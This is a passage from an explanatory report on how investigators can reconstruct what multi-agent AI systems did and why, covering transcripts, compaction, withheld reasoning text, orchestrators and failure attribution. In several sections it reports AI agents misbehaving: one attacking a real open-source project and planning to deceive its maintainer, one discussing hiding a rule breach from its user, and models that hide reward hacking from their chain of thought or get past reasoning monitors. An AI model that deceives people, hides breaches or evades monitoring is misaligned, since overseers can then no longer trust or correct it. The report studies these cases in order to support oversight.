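| Reasoning and cognition | What reasoning the model produced | Reasoning text, changes of model |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | Settings and their backups, persona files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What information it had accumulated | Daily notes, long-term memory, user profile |
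| Communication | Who exchanged messages with it, and how | Telegram and WhatsApp messages, attachments |
| Actions and effects | What it did | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs, register of sub-agents |

One file can belong to several kinds. A transcript directly records reasoning, communication and actions, and gives indirect evidence of the other two kinds, although the reasoning is often only the provider's summary. Gruber and Hilgert sorted the findings of the AutoGen study into the same five kinds. Every finding fit, but none fell under reasoning or actions. Much of the difference comes from design. OpenClaw stores its conversations and memory on the local disk because it uses them to maintain the agent's context, and investigators can use the same files as evidence.

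Several of these files record delegation. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the parent's transcript contains the tool call, with the task text and the sub-agent's session identifier. A session index may name the parent in a "spawnedBy" field. The sub-agent register lists each sub-agent's task and its start and end times.

To trace a delegation from parent to sub-agent, an investigator can take the session identifier from the parent's tool call and open the transcript with that name. To trace it from sub-agent to parent, the investigator looks up the parent in the index. OpenClaw may delete the index entry when the sub-agent finishes, depending on the cleanup setting. The sub-agent's transcript often remains, but to find the parent, the investigator then has to search other transcripts for the tool call that contains the sub-agent's identifier.

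The parent's instruction appears as a "user" message because each message a language model receives has a role, and "user" is the role of whoever gives the model its task. For a sub-agent, that is the parent agent. The investigator therefore can't tell from the label alone who sent a message, and has to establish this from the delegation records. Messages that a person sends through Telegram are easier to recognise, because OpenClaw stores them with a header giving the sender's name and account number and the time. Other channels may not provide such a header.

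These records last for very different lengths of time. OpenClaw's runtime logs, which record when each tool call started and ended, have a 24-hour limit, but OpenClaw enforces it only when its logging system starts or someone changes the logging settings. Older entries can therefore survive while the program keeps running, and an administrator who restarts it two days after an incident, perhaps to make it safe, may delete the logs of the incident.

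OpenClaw removes entries from the register of sub-agents either as soon as the sub-agent finishes or at a deadline, which by default is 60 minutes after the entry was created, so a missing entry is weak evidence that nothing was delegated. Transcripts last longer, because when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but only renames the transcript, adding the time of deletion.

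An investigator who arrives a week later may therefore find what each agent wrote and which tools it called, but not the logs and register that could confirm this. Gruber and Hilgert did not test how long the evidence lasts in practice, and they left out memory and network traffic. They class OpenClaw as a single-agent system because its sub-agents work under the main agent's authority. In their experiments, the transcripts of the main agent and its sub-agents were all on one disk. If a sub-agent runs on another company's machine, the main agent's transcript may contain only the task sent and the answer received, with an identifier that matches no file the investigator can open.

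## What an agent knew and why it acted

An investigator who has gathered every record of a run may know exactly what an agent did but not what text led it to do so. A transcript shows the agent's tool calls, but the input behind each call is everything in the model's context when it wrote the call, and many systems don't keep that text in the form the model received.

In the case of the deleted accounts, the orchestrator's transcript shows the policy agent's report arriving and a later instruction that omits the legal hold. The surrounding software may have shortened or removed the report in between, so an investigator can't conclude from the transcript alone that the orchestrator still had the hold in its context and left it out. If the software had removed the hold, rewriting the model's standing instructions to stress legal holds would not address the cause.

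The same request can lead to different actions when the context differs. Gruber and Hilgert found that when a user asked OpenClaw for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks.

### How software assembles a context

The software around the model assembles a new context for each call. It includes the standing instructions, tool descriptions and conversation so far, and may add notes from the agent's memory and documents retrieved for the task.

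Much of an agent's context never appears on the user's screen. Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, marks the agent's notes from previous sessions, details of the computer and a list of available tools as hidden. By default, the list gives only the names of outside tools, and the agent loads a full description when it needs one. The software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes, whichever comes first, so an investigator who finds a warning on line 350 can't assume that the agent had it in its context.

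Storing every assembled context would repeat a lot of text. If a conversation grows by 2,000 words with each call, it is 40,000 words long after 20 calls, but the software has sent the model 420,000 words in total. Developers therefore have good reason to store each piece once. To put the pieces back together, an investigator needs to know the rules the software followed at the time.

| Part of the context | Where a copy may survive | Why it may differ from what the model received |
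|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Settings files and their backups | The software adds details at run time |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's code, runtime logs | The tool may have changed, or the model may have had only its name |
| Memory notes | The current file, edits in the transcript | Somebody may have changed the file since, or only part of it may have loaded |
| Documents and tool results | The transcript | The software may have cleared or summarised them |
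| Earlier messages | The transcript | The software may have summarised them |

OpenClaw sometimes records which files it put into the prompt and how many characters each one contributed. An investigator can use the count to rule out versions of a file that have the wrong length. But Gruber and Hilgert found that this record may be missing or describe only the most recent state.

### Compaction and edited memory

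Compaction is the usual name for replacing older messages with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model writes the summary, either at the developer's request or automatically when the conversation reaches a set length. Developers can keep the latest turns word for word, and Anthropic suggests writing custom summarisation instructions if the default summary drops something a later turn needs.

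Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the automatic version, in which the service puts the summary in a marked block and drops every earlier message from later requests. If the developer's program still has those messages, an investigator can compare them with the summary to see what it left out. The block's position also shows when the model stopped working from the original messages.

OpenAI's version is harder to examine. Its service returns the compacted material as an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Developers may drop the items that came before it to speed up requests. If they keep no other copy, the investigator knows that the model received a condensed version of the earlier conversation but can't read the original or the condensed version.

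A readable summary may not reach the user's program either. Under a draft of Agent Client Protocol's *session compaction*, agents should not send that program a summary that exists only in encrypted form or could reveal hidden context.

Software can also remove text without summarising it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results before the prompt reaches the model. The developer's stored transcript can then still contain text that the model no longer had. A sub-agent's report comes back to its parent as a tool result, so it can be cleared in the same way.

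The missing legal hold therefore has at least three possible explanations. The orchestrator may have had the full report and failed to pass on the hold. A compaction summary may have recorded only that the policy check was complete. Or the software may have cleared the report as an old tool result. The stored messages could look the same in the first and third cases, so the investigator would also need the settings in force during the run to tell them apart.

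Memory files raise a similar problem, because the version on disk may be newer than the one the agent used. An investigator can often recover an older version by starting from a known text and applying the agent's recorded edits in order. For example, if the transcript contains the full text of a file the agent read at step 4 and a change it made at step 9, the investigator can work out the version at step 12. This fails if an employee edited the file in a text editor at step 10, because, as Gruber and Hilgert point out, the transcript won't contain changes made outside the agent's own tools.

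Some systems leave extra evidence just before compaction. Inspect, a model-testing program from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), can warn an agent to save important material to memory before its context shrinks. Those notes are readable but contain only what the agent selected.

### The reasoning text that providers release

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This text, often called a chain of thought, seems to explain why the agent acted, which the tool calls don't. Providers differ in how much of it they let an investigator read.

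Some models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, return the full text of their reasoning, but the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic now states that the visible text is never the raw chain of thought. Developers receive the full reasoning only as an encrypted copy, which their program sends back unchanged on later turns. A setting can leave out even the summary. Google's Gemini models also return summaries, with encrypted "thought signatures".

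In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching session logs on a personal computer for the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. On Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created an encrypted reasoning block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic says this protects private information if a transcript is shared or leaked. The precaution is sensible, but it also keeps the reasoning from an investigator who has lawfully obtained the transcript.

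When another model summarises an agent's reasoning, the record also reflects that model's choices. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos attacked a real open-source project. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model summarising the agent's reasoning refused, apparently because the agent was planning to deceive the project's maintainer. The record at that point contained the refusal instead of a summary.

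Gruber and Hilgert found the reasoning summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive, but an investigator who has only a summary can't tell whether a missing consideration was absent from the reasoning or dropped by the summariser.

### Does reasoning text show why an agent acted?

The argument for relying on reasoning text is that a model writes it before acting, and the text becomes part of the input for the words that follow. On a hard task, the model may need to write down intermediate results because it can't work out the whole answer at once. Anyone reading the text therefore sees part of the process that produced the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls this "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety in its subtitle.

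An agent's reasoning text may leave out things that influenced its action, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that mattered. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested for both problems by adding hints to exam-style questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning text mentioned it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out the hint.

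Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava questioned what the first of these tests measures, arguing in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. This is a fair objection to treating 25% as the share of honest explanations. But an investigator often needs to know which document or message influenced the agent, and reasoning that follows a hostile web page's argument without mentioning the page doesn't identify the source.

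The figures also come from older models answering test questions, so they can't be assumed to apply directly to a current agent deleting accounts. They still show that a fluent explanation can omit the influence that decided the outcome.

### How training changes the text

Whether a model mentions an influence depends partly on its training. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learned to exploit hints such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. The researchers gave high scores to wrong answers that matched the hints. Afterwards, 88% of the model's responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 6% when the researchers had first taught the model to acknowledge such influences.

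Training can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well that the designers did not intend. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it.

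*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training, and 36.4% by the end. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning text, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

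Google also examined a comparable run after removing the reasoning text from view, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The change makes the absence of any mention of a shortcut weaker evidence that the agent didn't take one. Suppose an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that an agent did or didn't take a shortcut, then finds no mention of one in the full reasoning text. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, and agents that take none never mention any, the probability that the agent took one falls from 50% to about 10%. If 36.4% go unmentioned, it falls only to about 27%. The investigator will seldom know which rate applies to the model in question.

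### What reasoning text can support

At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Google uses reasoning text to monitor its agents and avoids training directly against those monitors so that the text stays useful. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. Concealing a long, difficult plan therefore seems to reduce the model's performance more than concealing a simple choice.

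Reasoning text is most useful for showing that an agent had certain information before it acted. In the AISI incident, according to Obsolete, the agent wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and continued the attack. It had earlier gone back and forth on whether it was in a simulation. The statement doesn't prove why the agent continued, but it is strong evidence that the agent had considered that its target might be real.

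The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes another case, in which an agent received an unexpected tool response and broke an explicit rule. In its reasoning text, the agent identified the rule and a way to comply, and discussed hiding the breach from the user. The tool calls alone might have looked like a clumsy error. Anthropic's alignment researchers say the difference matters because a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. When they investigate such behaviour, they treat the reasoning text cautiously and also examine what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

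Applied to the orchestrator in the invented case, the text would support some conclusions much better than others.

| Reasoning text before the deletion instruction | What it supports | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "300 accounts are under hold" | The orchestrator still had this information | Why it left the hold out of the instruction |
| "The holds have expired" | The orchestrator produced a claim that the investigator can check | Whether that claim led to the deletion |
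| No mention of the hold | Very little | Whether the hold was still in the context |

The exact number in the first row matters because a model is unlikely to guess it, whereas a vague remark about legal requirements could have come from the model's general training.

Sardianos and colleagues are stricter, regarding an agent's explanations as "artifacts requiring explanation, not testimony". Their provenance graph gives such explanations no causal links because they worry that agents expecting an investigation will write excuses in advance. The rule is sound for claims about cause, where a misleading explanation could clear the wrong agent. Investigators can still use the explanations to decide which documents to look for and which events to test, since a false lead at that stage only wastes time.

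### When one agent's reason becomes another's input

In a multi-agent system, an explanation can also affect what happens next. A sub-agent's final message to its parent often contains reasons, which can influence the parent's decisions whether or not they are true.

Suppose the policy agent had checked only 1,000 of the 4,000 accounts before its tool stopped responding, and had reported that the other 3,000 were exempt from checking. The orchestrator might then write, "The remaining accounts are exempt, so deletion is safe." This could accurately explain why the orchestrator went ahead but still lead an investigator away from the failed tool. To find the fault, the investigator has to establish separately that the orchestrator relied on the report and that the report misdescribed the policy agent's work. The investigator needs the policy agent's own tool calls and results to establish the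 second point.

A longer chain of agents has more points where a reason can go missing. If each of three agents in a chain mentions the real influence on its decision 80% of the time, independently of the others, the complete chain of reasons appears in only about half of runs. Agents that run on the same model may well omit the same kinds of influence, so the assumption of independence is doubtful.

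A test by AISI suggests that one model's reasoning can mislead another. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of simulated work in which an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning text. OpenAI's published account does not give the number of records or explain the decline, and the reviewer was a monitor, not an agent continuing the work. Other researchers have found cases in which reasoning text helped a monitor catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using one model to investigate another, especially one from the same family, because the two may share blind spots.

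Shared memory can pass an unsupported reason on to other agents. If the policy agent saves "3,000 accounts exempt" to a notes file, a later agent may read it as an established fact, with no sign that a tool had failed. Sardianos and colleagues propose raising an alarm whenever an agent writes to memory based on untrusted material without a recorded check. The alarm would catch a claim copied from an unverified web page, but it could miss the policy agent's mistake if the system treated its own agents' reports as trusted.

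Compaction can have the same effect inside a single agent. When the software summarises the orchestrator's conversation, the summary may keep the conclusion that the accounts are exempt but drop the message it came from. The orchestrator then reasons from a claim whose source is no longer in its context.

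## Why orchestrators are hard to observe

An orchestrator decides how to divide a task, which agent gets each part and with what information, how to combine the results, and when to stop. It reads what other agents report and leaves the searching, checking and deleting to them, so it usually changes nothing outside the system directly.

### Three forms of orchestration

In the simplest kind of orchestrator, a developer writes the plan into ordinary program code before the run. If such a program had handled the inactive accounts, it would always have run the search, policy and deletion agents in that order, and one line of code would have determined which list the deletion agent received. An investigator could read that line and easily reproduce the fault, because it would recur in every similar run.

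Models now more often plan as they go. Anthropic's research system works this way, and OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a feature that does too. In OpenAI's feature, a root agent can start a tree of sub-agents and then writes the final response from their answers. The plan depends on what is in the model's context at each moment, so an investigator can't read it in advance.

Claude Code also offers a mixture of the two. For large jobs, according to Anthropic, the model writes a script that coordinates many sub-agents, and separate software runs it. The model chooses the plan, but a person can read the script afterwards and run it again. If the script handed the full list to the deletion agent, a person could find that fault by reading it, but might not learn why the model wrote it that way.

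A coordinator can also emerge among agents that nobody ranked. One agent starts handing out work and the others accept it, but no settings file names it as the orchestrator, so an investigator has to infer its role from the pattern of messages. A coordinator can emerge this way even in a system that began with a clear hierarchy. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a sub-agent with the messaging tool can restart another sub-agent that has finished. In an interactive session, the restarted agent reports to the sub-agent that restarted it, not to the main agent. OpenAI's agents had a coordinator, PHASEONE[big], in the attack on Hugging Face.

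### Choices that leave no event

Orchestrators are hard to observe because many of their decisions produce no tool call. They mainly decide how to divide a task, what to select or omit, how to weigh information and when to stop. The effects of these decisions appear in the records of other agents, which see only their own part of the task and send back condensed reports. Someone reading the logs can therefore follow the work without finding the decisions that shaped it.

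The deleted accounts support some steps of this argument better than others.

| Choice | In the deleted accounts | What the orchestrator's record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing | Checking and deleting went to different agents | Tool calls that started each agent |
| Selecting | The search agent's list went to the deletion agent | The attached list |
| Omitting | The instruction left out the legal hold | Nothing |
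| Weighing | The policy report had no effect on what to delete | Nothing, except perhaps reasoning text |
| Stopping | No agent compared the deletions with the holds | A final message |

Some of an orchestrator's decisions are observable, because dividing and selecting produce events. The structure of its plan is often the best recorded part of a run.

An orchestrator's decision to stop is harder to detect, because the run ends with an ordinary final answer whether the orchestrator chose not to check further or had nothing left to check.

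Omissions are also difficult because there are so many of them. Suppose the orchestrator's context held 30 passages when it wrote the deletion instruction, and the instruction drew on four. Comparing the texts reveals 26 omissions, nearly all of them made for good reason, but doesn't show which one mattered. To identify it, the investigator needs a standard from outside the run for what the instruction should have contained, such as the company's duty to preserve accounts under legal hold.

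When an orchestrator weighs conflicting reports, the only evidence of how it did so may be in the model's reasoning text, which providers often withhold. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, published by an open-source monitoring project, examined the files Claude Code had left on one developer's machine. Of the 2,604 files that contained reasoning blocks, 2,603 had no text in those blocks. If an orchestrator on that machine had read two conflicting reports and preferred one, its transcript would have shown both reports and an instruction based on one of them.

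The effects of an orchestrator's choices tend to appear in other agents' actions. For example, the deletion agent made all 4,000 deletions. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 220 failed runs of three agent systems and traced 18% to 29% of failures to orchestrators or planners, which had divided the task badly, picked the wrong agent or coordinated poorly. Such mistakes often stayed hidden until a later step failed. In a system called Magentic-One, an automated method identified the responsible step in 8% of cases when it came early in the run, compared with 52% when it came late. The people who labelled these failures had complete traces, including each agent's input. With only a list of actions, they would probably have blamed the agents that acted more often.

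### Losses in assignments and reports

Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the main agent writes the sub-agent's instruction even when a person asks for a particular sub-agent by name. If a user types "delete these, but leave anything under legal hold", the legal-hold exception may not reach the agent that does the deleting.

Standing rules can be lost in the same way. Most sub-agents in Claude Code load the project's instruction file, but two built-in ones, for exploring code and for planning, start without it. Anthropic reasons that the main agent still has the rules when it reads their results. If one of these sub-agents needs a rule, such as an instruction to ignore a certain folder, Anthropic advises users to restate it when they ask the main agent to delegate.

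This is reasonable for those two agents, which can't edit files, because the main agent can discard a result that breaks a rule. It would work badly for an agent that deletes accounts, because the main agent would apply the rule after the accounts were gone. Developers can switch off the instruction file for their own sub-agents, including ones that are allowed to make changes. An investigator should therefore check whether a rule was in the sub-agent's context before concluding that it ignored the rule.

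A sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context, so its transcript can't show what the orchestrator left out. But a fork, a sub-agent that inherits its parent's conversation, would have had the policy report in its context when it deleted the accounts, unless compaction had removed the report. If the report was still there, the investigator would have to ask why the fork deleted the accounts anyway. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code has let the model start forks on its own by default, so an investigator can't assume that every sub-agent started without its parent's conversation.

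Sub-agents also return less information than they read. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a sub-agent that reads a customer's full order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.) This reduction is deliberate, because a shorter context keeps the main agent focused.

Each layer of delegation condenses the material again. In the earlier tree of 85 agents, suppose that each of the 64 agents in the bottom layer reads 2,000 tokens and every sub-agent returns 100. The bottom layer reads 128,000 tokens in total. Their 16 parents each receive 400 tokens and return 100, and the four agents above do the same, so the orchestrator receives 400 tokens, about 0.3% of what the bottom layer read. A sentence about 300 accounts under legal hold would reach the orchestrator only if the agents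 at all three layers kept it in their summaries.

Condensed reports limit the information an orchestrator receives, but an investigator who has the sub-agents' own transcripts loses little. In *Inside the subagent trace file*, Pearce shows that the orchestrator's record in Claude Code contains totals, a count for each tool and the sub-agent's final summary, while the individual steps are in a separate file. The orchestrator's copy of a report may also differ slightly from the sub-agent's, because Claude Code scans each report before the orchestrator reads it and adds a backslash or a warning line where the text imitates the software's own messages.

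In the case of the deleted accounts, the policy agent's report mentioned the hold, so condensing was not the problem. If the report had read only "policy check complete", the orchestrator would have had no information about the hold to pass on. Comparing the policy agent's tool results with its final message would show whether the agent had left the hold out.

### Magentic-One's ledgers

Some designs make the orchestrator write down its judgements. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes a general-purpose system built on version 0.4 of AutoGen. When Walker and colleagues examined the AutoGen framework, it kept no lasting record of its agents' conversation. Magentic-One's orchestrator directs four other agents, which browse the web, read files, and write and run code.

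The orchestrator keeps two documents, called ledgers, and works in two loops. In the outer loop, it fills in the task ledger, which lists given or verified facts, facts to look up, facts to derive and educated guesses. It then adds a plan that assigns steps to agents. In the inner loop, it answers five questions in a progress ledger before each step. The right-hand column below shows how an orchestrator of this kind might have answered them just before the accounts disappeared.

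| Question in the progress ledger | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Is the request fully satisfied? | No |
| Is the team repeating itself? | No |
| Is the team making progress? | Yes |
| Which agent should act next? | The deletion agent |
| What instruction should it receive? | Delete the inactive accounts on the attached list |

If the team repeats itself or makes no progress, the orchestrator adds one to a counter. When the counter passes a threshold (two in the experiments), the orchestrator returns to the outer loop, where it analyzes what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again. At the end, the orchestrator reviews the full transcript and the ledger, and gives a final answer or its best guess.

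This helps an investigator a lot, because the choice of agent, the instruction and the decision to continue or stop are all written down in order, and the division between facts and guesses records some of the reasoning behind them. *AgentX* (2025), which compares several agent designs, reports that every agent in Magentic-One also receives the list of facts and the plan from the ledgers. The agents pass on their reflections on tool results, but not their full contexts.

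The ledgers would still have omitted the legal hold, even though every answer in the progress ledger would have been true. The orchestrator updates the task ledger when it returns to the outer loop, which in a run like this happens only if the team gets stuck. The orchestrator would have detected no problem, so the policy agent's report would have appeared in the conversation but not in the task ledger's list of facts. The deletion agent would have received a ledger written before anyone had checked for holds.

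The ledgers also have the same weaknesses as other reasoning text, because the model that writes them is describing its own decisions. The plan is a hint that neither the orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow, so a departure from it isn't necessarily a mistake. The agents clear their contexts after each new plan, so an investigator has to work out which plan was in force at a given step before saying what an agent knew.

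Later systems have changed the idea. *Magentic-UI* (2025) asks the user to approve each new plan, which adds a record of what a person agreed to. But an employee could have approved "find the inactive accounts, check them against the rules, delete them" without noticing the omission, because the plan itself was good. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research that uses a stricter ledger with four fields: an identifier, the task, its owner and its status. Software checks that every pending task has an owner, which makes it harder for an agent to use vague language to claim progress it hasn't made. This ledger would show who was supposed to delete the accounts and whether the task was finished, but it would not have caught the omission because it has no field for what the owner needed to know.

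### What research and coding agents leave behind

Anthropic's research system has no such ledger, but its lead agent saves its plan to memory at the start, because the software cuts off the context when it exceeds 200,000 tokens, which could lose the plan. An investigator can compare the saved plan with the instructions that followed.

After adding tracing, Anthropic's engineers also monitored patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions, without reading individual conversations, to protect users' privacy. These patterns alone can reveal some bad orchestration. For example, early versions of the system started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple queries, which would be obvious from a count. But in the case of the deleted accounts, the pattern would have looked normal, with three sub-agents each called once.

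The engineers found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the sub-agents behaved, so someone who studied only the sub-agents' settings could miss the cause.

In that system, as Anthropic described it in June 2025, the lead agent waited for each group of sub-agents to finish and couldn't redirect them in the meantime. This helped investigators, because a sub-agent's first instruction was its only one. Claude Code now starts sub-agents in the background by default, and the parent can send corrections while they work. An investigator who finds the original instruction also has to look for later messages that changed it.

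Sub-agents have become a standard feature of coding tools. In March 2026, Willison (2026) listed seven products with documentation for them, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor. The records these tools keep vary, even between two OpenAI services. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) contrasts Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the company's newer multi-agent service. Codex coordinates its sub-agents from the user's machine, and each sub-agent makes its own requests to the model. In the newer service, a single request can start a tree of sub-agents on OpenAI's servers.

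According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a Codex user can open and inspect each sub-agent's thread. When the coordination happens on the provider's servers, the user depends on what the provider sends back. In OpenAI's developer reference, the record of each request to start a sub-agent includes the identifier of the agent that made the request. However, the content that agents exchange may be encrypted. If it is, an investigator could establish that the orchestrator had assigned work to a deletion agent but be unable to read the assignment.

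Claude Code stores readable transcripts on the user's machine, with a separate file for each sub-agent, and deletes the sub-agents' files after 30 days by default. In Apache SkyWalking's first count, 12 of 41 session folders had lost the main agent's transcript, which is the orchestrator's own account of the run, but still had all the sub-agents' files.

An investigator could still discover the omission of the legal hold in such a session by comparing two surviving files. The policy agent's report, which included the hold, would be the last message in one file, and the deletion instruction, which left it out, would be the first message in the other. But only the main transcript would show whether the orchestrator had received the full report, whether compaction had removed it, and what the orchestrator told the employee afterwards. Compaction is a particular concern for orchestrators. All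 27 compactions that Apache SkyWalking counted were in main transcripts rather than sub-agents' files, although Claude Code can compact a sub-agent's context too.

About 96% of the sub-agents on that machine were started by scripts of the kind the model writes for large jobs. The software keeps each script and a journal that lists the run's sub-agents and the results they returned, but not the times. Of 2,436 results in the journals, 2,353 appeared nowhere else, so an investigator who collected only the transcripts would have missed most of what the sub-agents reported. All these figures come from one developer's machine and could be very different for someone with other habits.

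### An experiment with a hidden coordinator

An orchestrator may also be invisible to the agents it coordinates. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether this changes how agents behave, using 365 runs with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each.

Fukui compared three arrangements. In the first, one agent was the team's acknowledged leader and gave the others summaries under its own name. In the second, the same agent secretly coordinated the team. The others knew only that they were equal members of a team, and its edited summaries reached them as announcements that "Team policy has been updated". The third had no leader. Half the groups also received a long set of ethical instructions.

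In one task, the agents lived in a facility whose management system made increasingly coercive demands and finally ordered them to choose someone to send out into freezing weather. In the other, they reviewed a software specification that contained three planted errors in most runs. Agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write a monologue that only the researcher could read.

The main measure, a "dissociation index", rose with the share of actions that were private monologue and with the number of protective words, and fell with the number of sexual words. Among groups with the ethical instructions, those with a hidden coordinator scored 0.975 standard deviations higher than those with a visible leader (95% confidence interval 0.481 to 1.548). Groups with a visible leader did not differ significantly from groups without one.

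The share of monologue in those groups shows where the difference came from.

| Arrangement | Leader or coordinator | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Hidden coordinator | 43.7% | 11.2% |
| No leader | – | 6.1% |

The gap between the hidden coordinator and its own team was 3.56 standard deviations, the largest effect in the study. Fukui interprets it as a retreat by an agent whose power nobody acknowledges. A simpler explanation is that the coordinator was told in its instructions that the other members could not directly see its statements, so it had less reason to speak publicly and more reason to write privately. That can't explain why the other agents also wrote more monologue than agents in leaderless groups, but that effect was much smaller, at 0.50 standard deviations.

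In the software review, every group found at least one planted error, so the task was too easy to reveal any effect on the quality of the work. Fukui acknowledges this and several other limits. All the main results come from a single model. The measures count keywords, and nobody checked systematically whether they measure what their names suggest. The comparison between the coordinator and its team was not among the hypotheses registered in advance. The data therefore don't fully support psychiatric terms such as "dissociation".

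The coordinator also did little orchestrating. It redistributed messages at three scripted points in each run, but didn't divide the task, choose agents or decide when to stop. The study is evidence that concealing a coordinator can change how much agents built on one model write in private, but it provides little evidence about whether a hidden orchestrator makes a working system less safe.

Fukui searched the other agents' public and private text for words suggesting that they had noticed a coordinator. The search produced 16 matches in 260 checks, all false alarms. "Censored", for instance, referred to discussions of the Tiananmen Square protests. An investigator with only those agents' transcripts would have found unattributed policy announcements and no sign that another agent had written them.

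Yet the coordinator was completely visible to Fukui, who had its instructions, its edits and its private monologue. The reverse happened in the Claude Code sessions that had lost their main transcripts. The sub-agents had worked from a parent's instructions, but an investigator could no longer read the parent's side of the run. Keeping the orchestrator's full record preserves evidence whether or not the other agents know that the orchestrator exists. Telling them about it may be a good idea for other reasons, but doesn't preserve any evidence.

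### When a central orchestrator is easier to observe

An orchestrator arguably makes a system easier to investigate. If every assignment and report passes through one agent, that agent's record contains them all. In the tree of 85 agents, an investigator would follow 84 delegations instead of considering 3,570 pairs of agents that might have exchanged messages.

Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026) propose a design along these lines in *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*. A central layer divides the work, tracks each agent's state and keeps the activity logs. Agents may still message one another directly, but the central layer supervises and records these exchanges. They argue for this architecture but don't measure whether it helps investigators. Apache SkyWalking offers some indirect support, since it could connect 99.93% of the sub-agents on the developer's machine to whatever had started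 them.

The advantage depends on all information passing through the orchestrator. *SentinelAgent* (2025) draws Magentic-One with the orchestrator at the hub, but also includes a shared ledger that all the agents can reach, which gives them a second route for information. Files and direct messages between sub-agents provide other routes. An investigator who relied only on the orchestrator's record would miss whatever passed through these routes.

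It also depends on having only one orchestrator. When sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, each parent is an orchestrator for the agents below it. The tree of 85 agents has 21 orchestrators: the one at the top, the four below it and the 16 below those. In an interactive Claude Code session, only the summary from the top layer of sub-agents returns to the main conversation, so the record at the top covers the first four assignments but not the other 80.

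When one agent makes the decisions, losing its transcript can mean losing the evidence of how they were made. The sub-agents' files may still contain copies of the instructions the orchestrator sent and the reports it received, but any record of how it weighed those reports would be lost.

Under these conditions, an orchestrator also makes it easier to identify which agent was responsible for an omission. In the case of the deleted accounts, the orchestrator was responsible for passing on the hold because it was the only agent that had both the policy report and the deletion instruction. If the three other agents had worked as equals without an orchestrator, the policy agent might have told the deletion agent directly, and the accounts might have survived. But if no message about the hold had reached the deletion agent, the investigator would have had to establish which of the three should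 have sent it, and the system's design might not have given any of them that duty.

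## Finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure

To trace the deleted accounts to the orchestrator's instruction, somebody has to read the records and know the company's legal duties. This kind of work is called failure attribution, and developers have mostly done it by hand. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving the job to a language model and measured how often its answers matched those of human experts.

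### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues start from a mistake and ask whether correcting it would have saved the run. They imagine replacing the mistaken action with a correct one, leaving the earlier steps alone and adjusting the later ones. Let Z(τ) equal 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i,t) be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is a decisive error if

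Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

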